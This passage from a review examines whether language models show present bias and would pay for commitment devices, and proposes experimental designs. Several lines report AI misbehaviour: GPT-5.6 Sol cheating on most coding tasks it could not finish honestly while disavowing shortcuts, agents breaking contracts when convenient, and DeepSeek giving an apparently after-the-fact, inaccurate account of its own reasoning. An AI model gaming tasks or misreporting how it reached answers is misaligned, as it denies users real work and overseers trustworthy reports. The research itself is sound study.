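The descriptions could also make agents more patient. Telling a Gemini agent that it was neutral about sweets cut its odds of eating to about a sixth of what they were when the prompt didn't mention its attitude, as would happen if the agent were following the description.

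Describing a character to the model changes the odds that it will eat but does not determine the outcome. In one published run, a large Qwen3 model played a child who craved sweets and still waited to the end. In another, GPT-4o mini played an adult who was neutral about sweets and ate in the seventeenth minute.

The models could still have present bias even though they almost always wait when they aren't playing a character. Eating earns one point and waiting earns two, so a beta-delta agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 would also wait, because it values the two later points at 1.4. Only an agent with β below 0.5 would eat. A more sensitive test would raise the immediate reward to, for example, 1.6 points, so that the agent with β = 0.7 would eat.

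A model could also faithfully play someone who plans to wait but gives in when the marshmallow arrives. To test this, a researcher could ask the character for its plan a day before the task, then ask again with that plan in the prompt once the marshmallow is on the table. Like any test that uses a recorded plan, this one needs a control in which the marshmallow is still a day away when the character is asked again. If characters abandoned their plans about as often as real people do, they would be useful as simulated subjects. To learn whether the model itself revises its plans, the researcher would have to repeat the test without a character.

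## Do language models want to restrict their own later choices?

Nobody knows yet whether language models want to restrict their own later choices. Six searches of preprints on 4 December 2026 found no experiment that offered a model a costly restriction on its own later choice. Economists have run many such experiments on people, and their results show how to build one for models and how easily the answers could mislead.

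### What a lock is worth

Suppose again that a bank offers today to lock in the $120. The sophisticated agent with β = 0.7 values the $120 at $84 and the $100 it would otherwise take at $70, so it will pay up to $14 today for the lock. The naive agent and the exponential discounter see no use for the lock and pay nothing.

How much the agent will pay for commitment depends on when it has to pay. If the bank deducts its fee from the later payment, the agent will accept a fee of up to $20, because β discounts the fee along with everything else in the future. The same agent will show less demand for commitment if the experimenter charges the fee today.

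A more biased agent can be willing to pay less for a lock. If β is below five sixths, the sophisticated agent would take the $100 if left free, so it will pay up to 20β dollars today to prevent that. This comes to $16 if β is 0.8 and $10 if β is 0.5, because a more biased agent cares less about the lock's future benefit. If β is above five sixths, the agent will wait without a lock.

Small errors in self-knowledge can remove the demand for commitment. Suppose the agent's β is 0.7 but it believes its β is 0.85. It then expects to value the $120 at $102 when the $100 becomes available, so it expects to wait and turns down the lock. If it believed its β was 0.8, it would expect to value the $120 at $96, foresee taking the $100, and pay the full $14 for the lock.

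### Paying to avoid temptation

In 2001, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a different test, based on which menu of options a person prefers to choose from later. An extra option can't hurt someone without self-control problems, because they can ignore it. Someone who prefers a menu without the tempting option shows that having it available would make them worse off, even if they resisted it.

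In their model, each option has a value u, which reflects the person's considered judgement, and a temptation v:

value of a menu = highest (u + v) on the menu − highest v on the menu

Suppose u is 84 for the $120 and 70 for the $100, and only the $100 is tempting. The table shows what each menu is worth if the temptation is mild (v = 10) or strong (v = 30).

| Menu | Mild temptation | Strong temptation |
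|---|---|---|
| Only the $120 | 84 | 84 |
| Both payments | 74, and the agent waits | 70, and the agent takes the $100 |
| Only the $100 | 70 | 70 |

The mildly tempted agent always waits and never revises a plan, yet it would pay up to 10 to have the $100 removed from the menu. A sophisticated beta-delta agent that expected to wait would pay nothing. So a model that always sticks to its plans, as most do in the marshmallow task when they have no character to play, could still want a restriction, and its later choices alone would not reveal this.

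### How often people accept restrictions

*How are Preferences For Commitment Revealed?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) counted 31 studies that offered people commitment contracts for purposes such as saving, health and work. On average, 35 per cent of participants agreed to penalties for missing a goal, and 46 per cent agreed to have options removed.

In *Self Control and Commitment*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2015) varied how strictly an account restricted withdrawals. In two experiments, 1,045 American adults divided $50, $100 or $500 between an account that allowed withdrawals and one that discouraged or prohibited them until a date the participant chose. When both accounts paid the same interest, people who didn't want commitment had no reason to use the restricted one. Participants put nearly half their money in it, and still put in a quarter when it paid less interest than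 the unrestricted account.

Participants also deposited more in stricter accounts. They deposited least when early withdrawal cost 10 per cent, more when it cost 20 per cent, and most when it was impossible. Savers who know they are present-biased should behave this way, because a weak penalty may not stop them from withdrawing early. The pattern disappeared when the restricted account paid more interest than the unrestricted one. Beshears and colleagues suggest that the higher rate also attracted people who didn't want the restriction, and who deposited less as the account became stricter.

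The researchers called the restricted account the "Goal Account" and told participants that it could help them reach their savings goals. This may have encouraged deposits in general, but it explains the preference for strict accounts less well, since the label was the same at every level of strictness.

### Why present-biased people often decline

Few people buy restrictions on themselves outside experiments. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (2015), Laibson calculated that theory predicts this.

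His example is a household that has to spend an hour joining a pension plan and loses $5 for every day it delays. An hour of its time costs between $0 and $40, depending on how busy the day is, and the household learns the cost only on the day. Its β is 0.7. Before the first day, it can commit to joining on that day, when the hour will cost $20 on average.

If it stays free, it will do the task on the first day when the hour costs less than:

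0.7 × (5 + V)

V is the total cost the household expects, in time and further losses, if it leaves the task for later. Solving the model gives a V of about $16 and a threshold of just under $15. The household puts the task off more than it would like to, but keeping its choice open still costs less than the $20 because it can wait for a quiet day.

With these figures, a free lock is attractive only if the loss is between about $11 and $37 a day. Below that range, flexibility is worth more than the lock, and above it, the household would act at once without one. If the household believes its β is 0.85, the range shrinks to between $15 and $27, and a fully naive household would not want the lock at any loss. Even at the most favourable loss, about $22 a day, the lock saves a fully sophisticated household only about $2, so the household would turn it down at a price of $5.

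A language model that declined a lock might therefore be present-biased and sophisticated but value flexibility more. An experiment can reduce this ambiguity by fixing the payments and ruling out surprises. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), which discusses people's choices about personal data, also suggests offering people both a way to bind themselves and a way to keep their options open. Their choice helps to show whether they worry more about temptation or uncertainty. Someone who recognises neither problem is unlikely to pay for either option.

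### Contracts to go to the gym less

Laibson's result makes the high take-up of commitment contracts in experiments puzzling. Carrera and colleagues suspected that some participants misjudged what the contracts were worth or wanted to please the researchers. Mistakes do not cancel out when the choice is yes or no. If nobody in a study wants a contract but each person has a 30 per cent chance of accepting it by mistake, take-up will be about 30 per cent.

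They looked for such mistakes in an experiment with 1,292 gym members. Participants could choose $80 unconditionally, or $80 only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next month. The second option could never pay more, so a person should choose it only to put pressure on themselves. The researchers then offered the opposite contract, which paid the $80 only to those who went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times.

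| Contract | Share who accepted |
|---|---|
| At least 8 visits | 64% |
| At least 12 visits | 49% |
| At least 16 visits | 32% |
| Fewer than 8, 12 or 16 visits | 28–34% |

People who accepted contracts to visit the gym more were also the most likely to accept contracts to visit less. Seeing the gym as a temptation might explain why some people want to go less, but no standard theory of self-control explains wanting both. At the goal of 16 visits, people accepted the two kinds of contract at about the same rate. Carrera and colleagues ruled out that participants had confused the two offers or stopped paying attention.

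Learning about their own habits also reduced people's demand for commitment. When the researchers drew participants' attention to their past attendance and to how far previous participants had overestimated their own, take-up of contracts for more visits fell by 7 percentage points. People who know their weakness better also know that they are more likely to miss the goal and lose the $80, so they may want less commitment, although under the usual interpretation they should want more.

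Answers in other experiments have been just as hard to explain. Carrera and colleagues cite Séverine Toussaert's study of menu choices, in which only a third of participants were fully consistent with any theory of time inconsistency or costly self-control.

They propose asking people to forecast their gym visits and then say how much they would pay for a reward of $1 per visit. Someone who expects 10 visits and only wants the money should value the reward at about $10. Anyone who would pay noticeably more is paying to change their own behaviour. On average, participants would pay between $0.83 and $2.10 for each extra visit they expected the reward to produce, which implies that they believed their β was between 0.74 and 0.93. They also went to the gym less than they had forecast, so they were only partly sophisticated.

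### Contracts between agents

Research on language models has used the term "commitment device" mostly for agreements with someone else. In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) let GPT-4 agents propose penalties in games where each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if they all cooperate. In a pricing version of the prisoner's dilemma, one agent calculated that breaking an agreement would earn $15 ($30 minus a $15 penalty), less than the $20 from keeping it. When such agreements were available, the two players' combined reward rose from 20 to 60.

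An agent with no conflict between its present and future preferences would also sign these contracts, accepting a penalty on itself because the other player accepts the same one. Economists call this strategic commitment.

Another game looks closer to self-control. Several agents pick apples that grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so picking too many now means fewer later. When the agents could agree to a penalty for picking where apples were scarce, the apples lasted 18 rounds on average instead of 13. But an agent that leaves an apple also risks losing it to a rival, so it may want the penalty to restrain the others. If an agent playing alone paid for a penalty on its own picking, it could only be guarding against its own later choices or mistakes.

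Two benchmarks from 2026 also test contracts between agents. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, models negotiated the terms of their own contracts and performed poorly when the parties were in unequal positions. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* found that agents broke their contracts when it was convenient. This matters for tests of self-commitment because a promise to wait does not restrict a model unless something enforces the promise.

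### A model that told itself to stop

The closest any model seems to have come to restricting itself was in Tagliabue and Dung's *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), which put Claude models in a text environment with four rooms of letters to read. In one condition, a model earned coins for entering a room, 2 for the one with its favourite topics and 20 for the one with letters criticising it.

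In one of ten runs under this condition, Claude Opus 4 stopped in the hallway and wrote that it had to "resist the temptation to simply accumulate coins". It decided not to visit more rooms and wrote about its own hypocrisy instead. Later it entered a room anyway, read nothing, then returned to the hallway and stayed there until the run ended.

This was a resolution, not a commitment in the economist's sense, because the model gave up no payment for the ban and the software left every room open. The coins also had no stated use, so it is unclear what the model would have lost by collecting or leaving them. One run out of ten is too few to show a tendency.

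### A lock that the model did not choose

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* that a restriction can greatly change a model's results. They gave models $100 to play a slot machine that returned three times the stake on 30 per cent of spins. A player loses an average of 10 cents per dollar staked, so the best policy is not to play. The researchers varied how much freedom a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had over its stake.

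| Rule for the stake | Games that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Fixed at $70 by the researchers | 2% |
| Chosen once, up to $70, then locked | 5% |
| Chosen again each round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Chosen again each round, up to the whole balance | 80% |

Letting the model choose its stake did little harm as long as it could not change the stake later. With a locked stake, it usually stopped after its first loss, but when it could change the stake freely, it played for about 16 rounds. A sophisticated agent in its position would have paid to lock the stake. However, Lee and colleagues assigned the rules and never asked the model which it preferred.

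They also asked models to set their own target for winnings, and in 25 to 37 per cent of these games the model explicitly raised its target during play. This resembles plan revision, but wins and losses had given the model new information since it set the target. The game is also about risk and offers no choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one.

### How to test a model

A valid test has to connect a model's plan, its later choice and its willingness to pay for commitment. It can use the $100 and $120 payments, with a third option of $50 in month 1 that no one should want. The model answers in its own voice. The prompt does not tell it to maximise its total, because if it did, waiting would show only that the model follows instructions.

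1. Ask in advance which payment the model wants.
2. Present the same options once the $100 is available, with the plan in the prompt. Repeat this in a control where all the payments are still a month further away, because a recorded plan can itself change the answer.
3. In a separate conversation, ask the model to forecast what it will choose when the $100 is available.
4. Offer a lock for $5 today that removes the $100 from the later choice.
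5. Offer two other locks at the same price. One removes the $50, which is useless, and the other removes the $120, like the contract to go to the gym less.
6. Carry out the model's decision. If it buys a lock, the software deducts the price and deletes the option.

The price in step 4 has to be above zero because a free lock makes no difference to an agent that doesn't need it, so the order of the options could decide its answer. Buchanan and Foster found this kind of instability when models were close to indifferent between two investments, although the same models rejected options that were clearly worse. At $5, the lock is clearly a bad deal for an agent that doesn't need it and a good one for the sophisticated agent, which would pay up to $14.

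The price also has to exceed the lock's value as protection against random mistakes. Suppose a model doesn't discount at all but takes the $100 by mistake one time in five. It loses $20 each time, so a lock would save it $4 on average, and it might sensibly buy one for $2. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a way to account for such mistakes by estimating a model's preferences together with its limited planning, its tendency to repeat itself and its random mistakes, so that the last three aren't mistaken for preferences.

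A model's forecast of its choice can't replace the observed choice. In Ozer and Nti's study, GPT-5.6 Sol never endorsed a shortcut when asked about hypothetical dilemmas, but it cheated in 86 per cent of its attempts at coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. In this test, a model that forecasts that it will wait and then takes the $100 fits the description of a naive agent, provided it doesn't do the same in the control. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) tested 15 models on how well they anticipate their own behaviour, though not in choices over time.

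Deleting the option in step 6 matches how theorists model commitment. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) represents a task as a network of possible steps and a commitment device as a change made to that network before the agent starts. Such a change is easy to arrange for a language model because software already controls which actions the model can take.

The table shows what different responders would do. The exponential agent has δ = 0.9, and the naive and sophisticated agents have β = 0.7.

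| Responder | Plan | Choice when the $100 is available | Forecast | Buys the $5 lock on the $100? | Buys the other locks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Wait | Waits | Will wait | No | No |
| Naive | Wait | Takes the $100 | Will wait | No | No |
| Sophisticated | Wait | Takes the $100 | Will take the $100 | Yes | No |
| Mildly tempted (Gul and Pesendorfer) | Wait | Waits | Will wait | Yes | No |
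| Noisy | Varies | Varies | Varies | Sometimes | About as often |
| Imitating | What people in its training text would want | What they would do | What they would expect | If the offer resembles a familiar commitment device | If the wording is similar |

The exponential agent and the mildly tempted one differ only in whether they buy the $5 lock on the $100. The other two locks help identify the noisy responder, which buys them about as often as the first. A model that answers to please the experimenter would also tend to buy all three. The researchers should describe the locks in the same neutral words, because a name like "Goal Account" would reveal which one the model is expected to choose.

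A further control is specific to language models, which may treat the chooser in a new conversation as someone else. Researchers could offer the model the same lock on a different model's choice. If it pays just as readily for that lock, its purchase shows a general preference for patient outcomes rather than a specific wish to restrict its own later choices.

The imitating responder is the hardest to identify, because its training text describes people who buy locks and explains why they do. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked a model how it had chosen between two payments, it replied that it had no preferences of its own and had applied a discount rate common in studies of people. That explanation may be inaccurate, but a model that worked this way could reproduce the entire sophisticated row.

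Varying the lock's price would make imitation harder. Researchers can estimate the model's β with a separate static test. If β is below five sixths, the theory predicts that the model should pay at most 20β dollars for the lock today. A model with a β of 0.7 should buy the lock at $13 and refuse it at $15. Raising the later payment from $120 to $130 should raise that model's limit from $14 to $21. If the later payment is $150, the model should wait for it without the lock, and so refuse the lock at any price. A model that is only repeating what people say about commitment has no obvious reason to change its answers at these points.

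## Do the patterns come from imitation, miscalculation or internal conflict?

No experiment has yet traced a language model's choices over time to a cause. Some results look like imitation of people and others look like miscalculation, but the unusual patience of recent models fits neither explanation well. Models may also make two conflicting evaluations, but no experiment so far could have detected such a conflict.

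### Four explanations

"Imitation" can mean repeating what researchers have published or answering as an ordinary person would. The two meanings lead to different predictions, so the table lists them separately.

| Explanation | What the model does | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Reproduces results or textbook answers from studies of discounting | Human-like answers to famous questions, but not to the same choice with new amounts or a new setting |
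| Portrayal | Answers as a typical person would | Human-like answers to unfamiliar questions too, which change with the character in the prompt |
| Error | Tries to weigh amounts against delays and gets it wrong | Inconsistent answers, and similar mistakes in problems that involve no delay |
| Internal conflict | Evaluates the same options in two ways that favour different choices | A choice that researchers can change by altering either evaluation on its own |

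More than one explanation can be true of the same model. It might repeat a textbook answer to one question and miscalculate on the next.

Economic games provide some evidence for portrayal. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a test of how probable each answer would be among real people. On average, language models' answers were more probable than people's own answers. This can happen because people often give unusual answers, while a model mostly gives typical ones. Human answers also tended to form several clusters and the models' answers only one, as if the models were all portraying the same average person.

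### A model's account of its own answer

Mazyaki and colleagues asked some of the models to explain their answers. DeepSeek had given question 7 as its switching point, which meant waiting for 20 cents in four weeks instead of taking 14 cents in one week. When the researchers asked how it knew, it replied that it had no preferences and had used "a model of common human decision-making". It identified the task as a classic experiment, mentioned Laibson's work, and claimed to have applied a commonly observed discount rate to give a believable answer. Qwen3 and Gemini also described their answers as simulations of a typical person, while Grok justified its answer with a rate calculation.

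The answers are roughly what this account would predict. Kirby's participants who did not use drugs had a k of 0.013 a day. Someone with that k would be almost exactly indifferent between 16 cents in one week and 20 cents in four weeks, and would therefore switch at question 5 or 6. DeepSeek gave 7 and later 5, Gemini gave 6, and Qwen3 gave 5 and later 4.

But DeepSeek's explanation contains three mistakes. It called the increase from 14 to 20 cents about 30 per cent, when it is 43 per cent. It also stated that switching at question 5 showed less willingness to wait than switching at question 7, when the opposite is true. And it cited people's impatience for immediate rewards, although neither payment was immediate. If DeepSeek had calculated its answer the way it described, it probably would not have made all three mistakes. It may have composed the explanation afterwards from the same literature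 on discounting.

Other research also gives reason to doubt such reports. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes the information a model contains from the information it uses and from the information it can draw on when it assesses itself. It cites an experiment in which Lindsey inserted known concepts into models' internal activity and asked the models about their own states. Under the best conditions, the most capable models succeeded in only about 20 per cent of trials. DeepSeek's account therefore suggests that recall or portrayal is possible but can't establish either.

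### Hyperbolic choices without a delay

People's hyperbolic choices may come partly from miscalculation. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tested this by giving people equivalent problems with and without a delay.

Researchers recruited 500 people online and asked them two sets of questions. In one set, each person compared a payment such as $50 in 12 months with smaller sums today. In the other set, the "mirrors", all the money was payable immediately, and each person compared smaller sums with $50 reduced 12 times, each time by 4 per cent of what was left. The questions about delays were hypothetical, but participants had a chance of receiving what they chose in the mirrors, so a wrong valuation could cost them money.

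The correct answer in a mirror is 50 × 0.96^n, where n is the number of steps in which the payment shrinks. Suppose someone estimates this instead of calculating it, and treats small and large numbers of steps as closer to the middle of the range than they are. The table shows what would happen if this person treated 1 step as 6 and 84 steps as 48.

| Times shrunk | Correct value of $50 | Person's value | Apparent loss per step |
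|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48.00 | $39.14 | 22% |
| 84 | $1.62 | $7.05 | 2.3% |

The true loss is 4 per cent at every step, but the person seems very impatient over one step and very patient over 84. This hyperbolic pattern comes entirely from responding too little to the number of steps.

Enke and colleagues found this pattern in the mirrors, where people undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. In the questions about delays, the annual discount rate implied by people's choices fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of waiting. In the mirrors it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 extra steps, 86 per cent as much.

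The researchers then fitted the beta-delta model to the mirrors and recovered the correct δ of 0.96, along with a β of 0.85. That β could only reflect mistakes here, though economists would normally interpret it as strong evidence of present bias. Each person's valuations in the mirrors also predicted their valuations of delayed payments, with a correlation of 0.34.

Two further experiments supported the same conclusion. In one, 645 people made choices about delayed money and stated how certain they were of their valuations. As the delay grew from about 1 to 84 months, the implied annual discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 when people were uncertain, but only by a factor of 2 when they were certain. Enke and colleagues estimate that errors cause at least 90 per cent of the decline in impatience as delays lengthen. In the other experiment, people's choices became more hyperbolic when the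 questions were made harder by writing amounts as sums, such as "(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" for $40, and allowing only 25 seconds.

However, errors did not explain why people became more patient when both payments were delayed. A delay of four or six months lowered the implied annual rate by 4.2 percentage points, whereas adding the same number of steps to both payments in the mirrors raised the rate by 3.8 points. Enke and colleagues therefore recommend measuring present bias by comparing choices between a near pair of payments and a distant pair, instead of inferring it from the shape of a discount curve. The present bias they measured this way was real but much smaller than they would have inferred from the curve.

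In an earlier version of their paper, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) suggested that miscalculation helps explain why people want less commitment than models of present bias predict. Someone who has only miscalculated has no temptation to guard against.

These results complicate the comparison between models and people, because a model that imitates people accurately will reproduce any mistakes in their answers without miscalculating anything itself. Mazeika and colleagues found that hyperbolic curves fit models' choices better as the models grew. That pattern could therefore come from copied human errors, the models' own errors, or present bias.

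### The same control for language models

Researchers could ask language models to choose between $50 in 12 months and a smaller sum today. A mirror prompt would offer a choice between $50 reduced by 4 per cent 12 times and a sum smaller than $50, both payable today. Each question would need a fresh conversation and no assigned character, because a model playing a person might imitate human mistakes in the mirrors as well. The mirror prompt should also ask for the option that pays more, so that every mirror question has a correct answer.

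If a model's choices were equally hyperbolic in the delay problems and in their mirrors, which involve no delay, error would be the simplest explanation. If they were hyperbolic only when there was a delay, the cause would have to be something missing from the mirrors. Comparing answers with and without written reasoning would also help. A model that can write out the multiplication should value the mirrors correctly. If its choices about delays were still hyperbolic, bad arithmetic could not be the reason.

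One search of preprints found no study that had given these mirrors to language models, although it could easily have missed one. In a related check, Fish and colleagues told models which interest rate to apply. The models chose correctly at least 94 per cent of the time, so recent models can usually do this kind of calculation. But the payments were still delayed, and Fish and colleagues didn't examine whether the remaining errors produced a hyperbolic pattern.

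The mirrors would not rule out every kind of error. They include the rate at which money shrinks, but a model choosing between delayed payments has to supply its own rate. If it picked a higher rate for one month than for five years, it could appear hyperbolic even if it calculated perfectly.

### The argument from imitation

The case for imitation usually runs as follows:

1. Developers train language models to predict text that people wrote.
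2. That text contains many examples of impatience.
3. The models' answers resemble those of impatient people.
4. The models' answers are therefore imitations.

Language models learn from human writing, but *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* notes that further training to make a model an assistant can move its answers away from human ones. Human writing also contains advice to save as well as examples of impatience, so a model that imitates it could be either patient or impatient.

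The resemblance to people is also uneven, as the models' scores on the Kirby questionnaire show. Even a close resemblance would not prove imitation, because Enke and colleagues have shown that calculation errors can produce the same pattern.

A better test is to change what a model reads about people and see whether its own choices change to match. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) ran this test on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B, using choices about money and risk that involved no delays.

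In one experiment, researchers described two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show that people prefer Tenits, since anyone would rather have the larger amount. But it made the models more likely to choose a sure payment in Tenits, by about as much as reported choices that did reveal a preference.

Another experiment concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models summaries of published research on people and then offered them gambles. The table shows the weight given to a loss divided by the weight given to an equal gain.

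| What GPT-4o read first | Weight in people, according to the summary | Weight in GPT-4o's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.09 |
| A summary reporting almost no loss aversion | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| A summary reporting strong loss aversion | 1.96 | 1.79 |

Qwen2.5 changed much less, from 1.05 after the first summary to 1.17 after the second. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information in the summary, so part of the change may come from following that instruction.

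That problem matters less in an experiment where the researchers described an invented study to the models and then offered them the same gambles. Both models were more loss-averse when the study's participants were described as loss-averse. The number of participants, 43 or 10,583, made almost no difference, which suggests that the models were copying the result rather than weighing it as evidence.

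But copying had limits. In an experiment with a genuine preference between the two currencies, the models followed that preference in 37.5 per cent of runs when doing so cost nothing, and in 17 per cent when it halved the expected winnings.

These experiments show that models can imitate reported human behaviour even when researchers call it a bias. They do not show that models do this when nobody has mentioned other people, or that imitation explains choices over time. Researchers could test this directly by telling models in some runs that people in a study were very impatient, telling them in other runs that people were patient, and comparing the models' own discount rates.

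### Why the origin of a pattern doesn't settle how it works

A model that learned present bias from human text could still contain an internal conflict, because where a tendency comes from is a separate question from how it operates. Similarly, a child may learn to multiply by copying a teacher but later work out products the teacher never wrote down.

A language model could develop an internal conflict by learning to predict people. Tracking both a character's reasons for saving and the attraction of spending would help the model predict what the character will do after resolving to save. Training might therefore produce two internal evaluations that push the prediction in different directions. If the same evaluations were active when the model chose for itself, it would have a real conflict, even though it had learned that conflict from people.

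This possibility doesn't make the conflict likely. A network could instead learn that people in certain situations usually take the money, and predict that choice without evaluating anything twice. Both kinds of network might give the same answers, so their resemblance to people doesn't favor either account.

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found a case where language models and people behaved alike for different reasons. In tasks where the chooser learns about the options from experience, the models made human-like choices overall. But they relied strongly on the most recent outcomes, and their choices depended on those outcomes in a very different way from people's.

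### What would count as internal conflict

To show an internal conflict, researchers would need evidence that a model meets three conditions:

1. It has two evaluations of the same dated options, based on the same information.
2. Researchers can alter each evaluation without altering the other.
3. The model's choice depends on which evaluation prevails.

Requiring equal information excludes disagreements that arise only because one part of a system has less information than another. Agolli describes an imaginary agent that keeps a conclusion because of an internal signal that its reasoning was sound. The part that assesses the agent's conclusions can't use this signal and rejects the conclusion. If that part could use the signal, the disagreement would disappear. In a genuine conflict, the two evaluations would still favour different choices even if both were based on all the same information.

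Altering the evaluations separately matters because choices alone can't show how many evaluations a model has. Suppose an agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 chooses $100 today over $120 in a month. It might value the later payment at $84 in a single evaluation. Or it might have a long-term evaluation that puts the $120 ahead by $20 and an attraction to immediate money that puts the $100 ahead by $36. Both descriptions give the $100 a net lead of $16, and an equivalent calculation works for any other pair of payments.

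Suppose researchers could find and adjust two such evaluations inside a model. If they reduced the attraction from 36 to 18, the long-term margin of 20 would exceed it by 2 and the model would wait. If they then reduced the long-term margin to 10, with the attraction still at 18, the model would take the $100 again. This pattern would be good evidence of a conflict, provided each adjustment left the other evaluation unchanged.

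*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses a simpler model of choice. It multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on the delay and predicts that the language model will choose the option with the higher result. This involves only one evaluation, but the weight can vary with delay in any way, including one that produces present bias. Evidence for internal conflict would therefore have to include something this simpler model can't explain.

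Mráz and Shenk tried to change Qwen3's advice about money by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it answers. They derived the pattern from short-term and long-term answers to other questions. Making a model more patient this way would not be enough to show internal conflict, because the pattern may have weakened one of two competing evaluations or changed the discount rate in a single evaluation.

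Written reasoning isn't enough to meet the criterion either. A model may list arguments for both payments before it answers, but it could be portraying someone making up their mind. A model also doesn't meet the criterion if it chooses the later payment when answering as itself and the earlier one when playing a child, because the two prompts give it different information.

### How the explanations fit the results

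The table compares recall, portrayal and error with the main results. It leaves out internal conflict because none of these experiments changed two evaluations separately.

| Result | Fits well | Fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Recent models are several times more patient than people on the Kirby questionnaire | – | Recall of human results; portrayal of a typical person |
| Sixteen models stay patient when choosing between unfamiliar sums | – | Recall |
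| Gemini 1.5 Pro always reverses on a textbook question, but much less often in business scenarios | Recall | Portrayal |
| Hyperbolic curves fit larger models better | Recall; portrayal | Error, if larger models calculate better |
| GPT-3.5 almost ignores the size of the later payment | Error | Portrayal |
| Most models that Tak and colleagues tested respond to delays and amounts in no orderly way | Error | Portrayal |
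| Recent models choose correctly when told which interest rate to use | – | Error in arithmetic |
| Agents in the marshmallow task almost always wait without a character | Portrayal, when they do have one | – |
| A follow-up about pressure raises k 12.6-fold | Portrayal of a person under pressure | Recall of one fixed human rate |

The follow-up result may also be a response to what the experimenter seems to want, which none of the four explanations covers.

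Bini and colleagues' results allow a more general comparison of imitation and miscalculation. Newer models gave more human-like answers about preferences than older ones did, but advanced large models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities. If miscalculation caused both kinds of bias, better models should have improved on both. The results fit better with the idea that these models can reason well but answer questions about preferences as a person would. However, only one of the preference questions was about time, and telling the models to be rational reduced their biases, which either explanation would allow.

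The models' patience on the Kirby questionnaire is the hardest result to explain as imitation, but the models may be imitating someone other than a typical person. In a pilot study, Ozer and Nti found that Qwen chose to wait on all 27 Kirby items and explained that an "AI has no immediate financial need or subjective time preference". It may have been portraying an AI, just as a model choosing for a user may portray a financial adviser. When the researchers told Qwen it was under pressure, it took the immediate money on 21 items.

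This reply could make imitation impossible to disprove, because human text contains both patient and impatient characters. Whatever a model chose, someone could find a character it might be imitating. To test the explanation, researchers have to name the character before the experiment and predict its choices. For example, a model that imitates a financial adviser should choose to wait for a later payment only if the return is close to or above what savings accounts pay, and its discount rate should rise and fall with the interest rates mentioned in the prompt.
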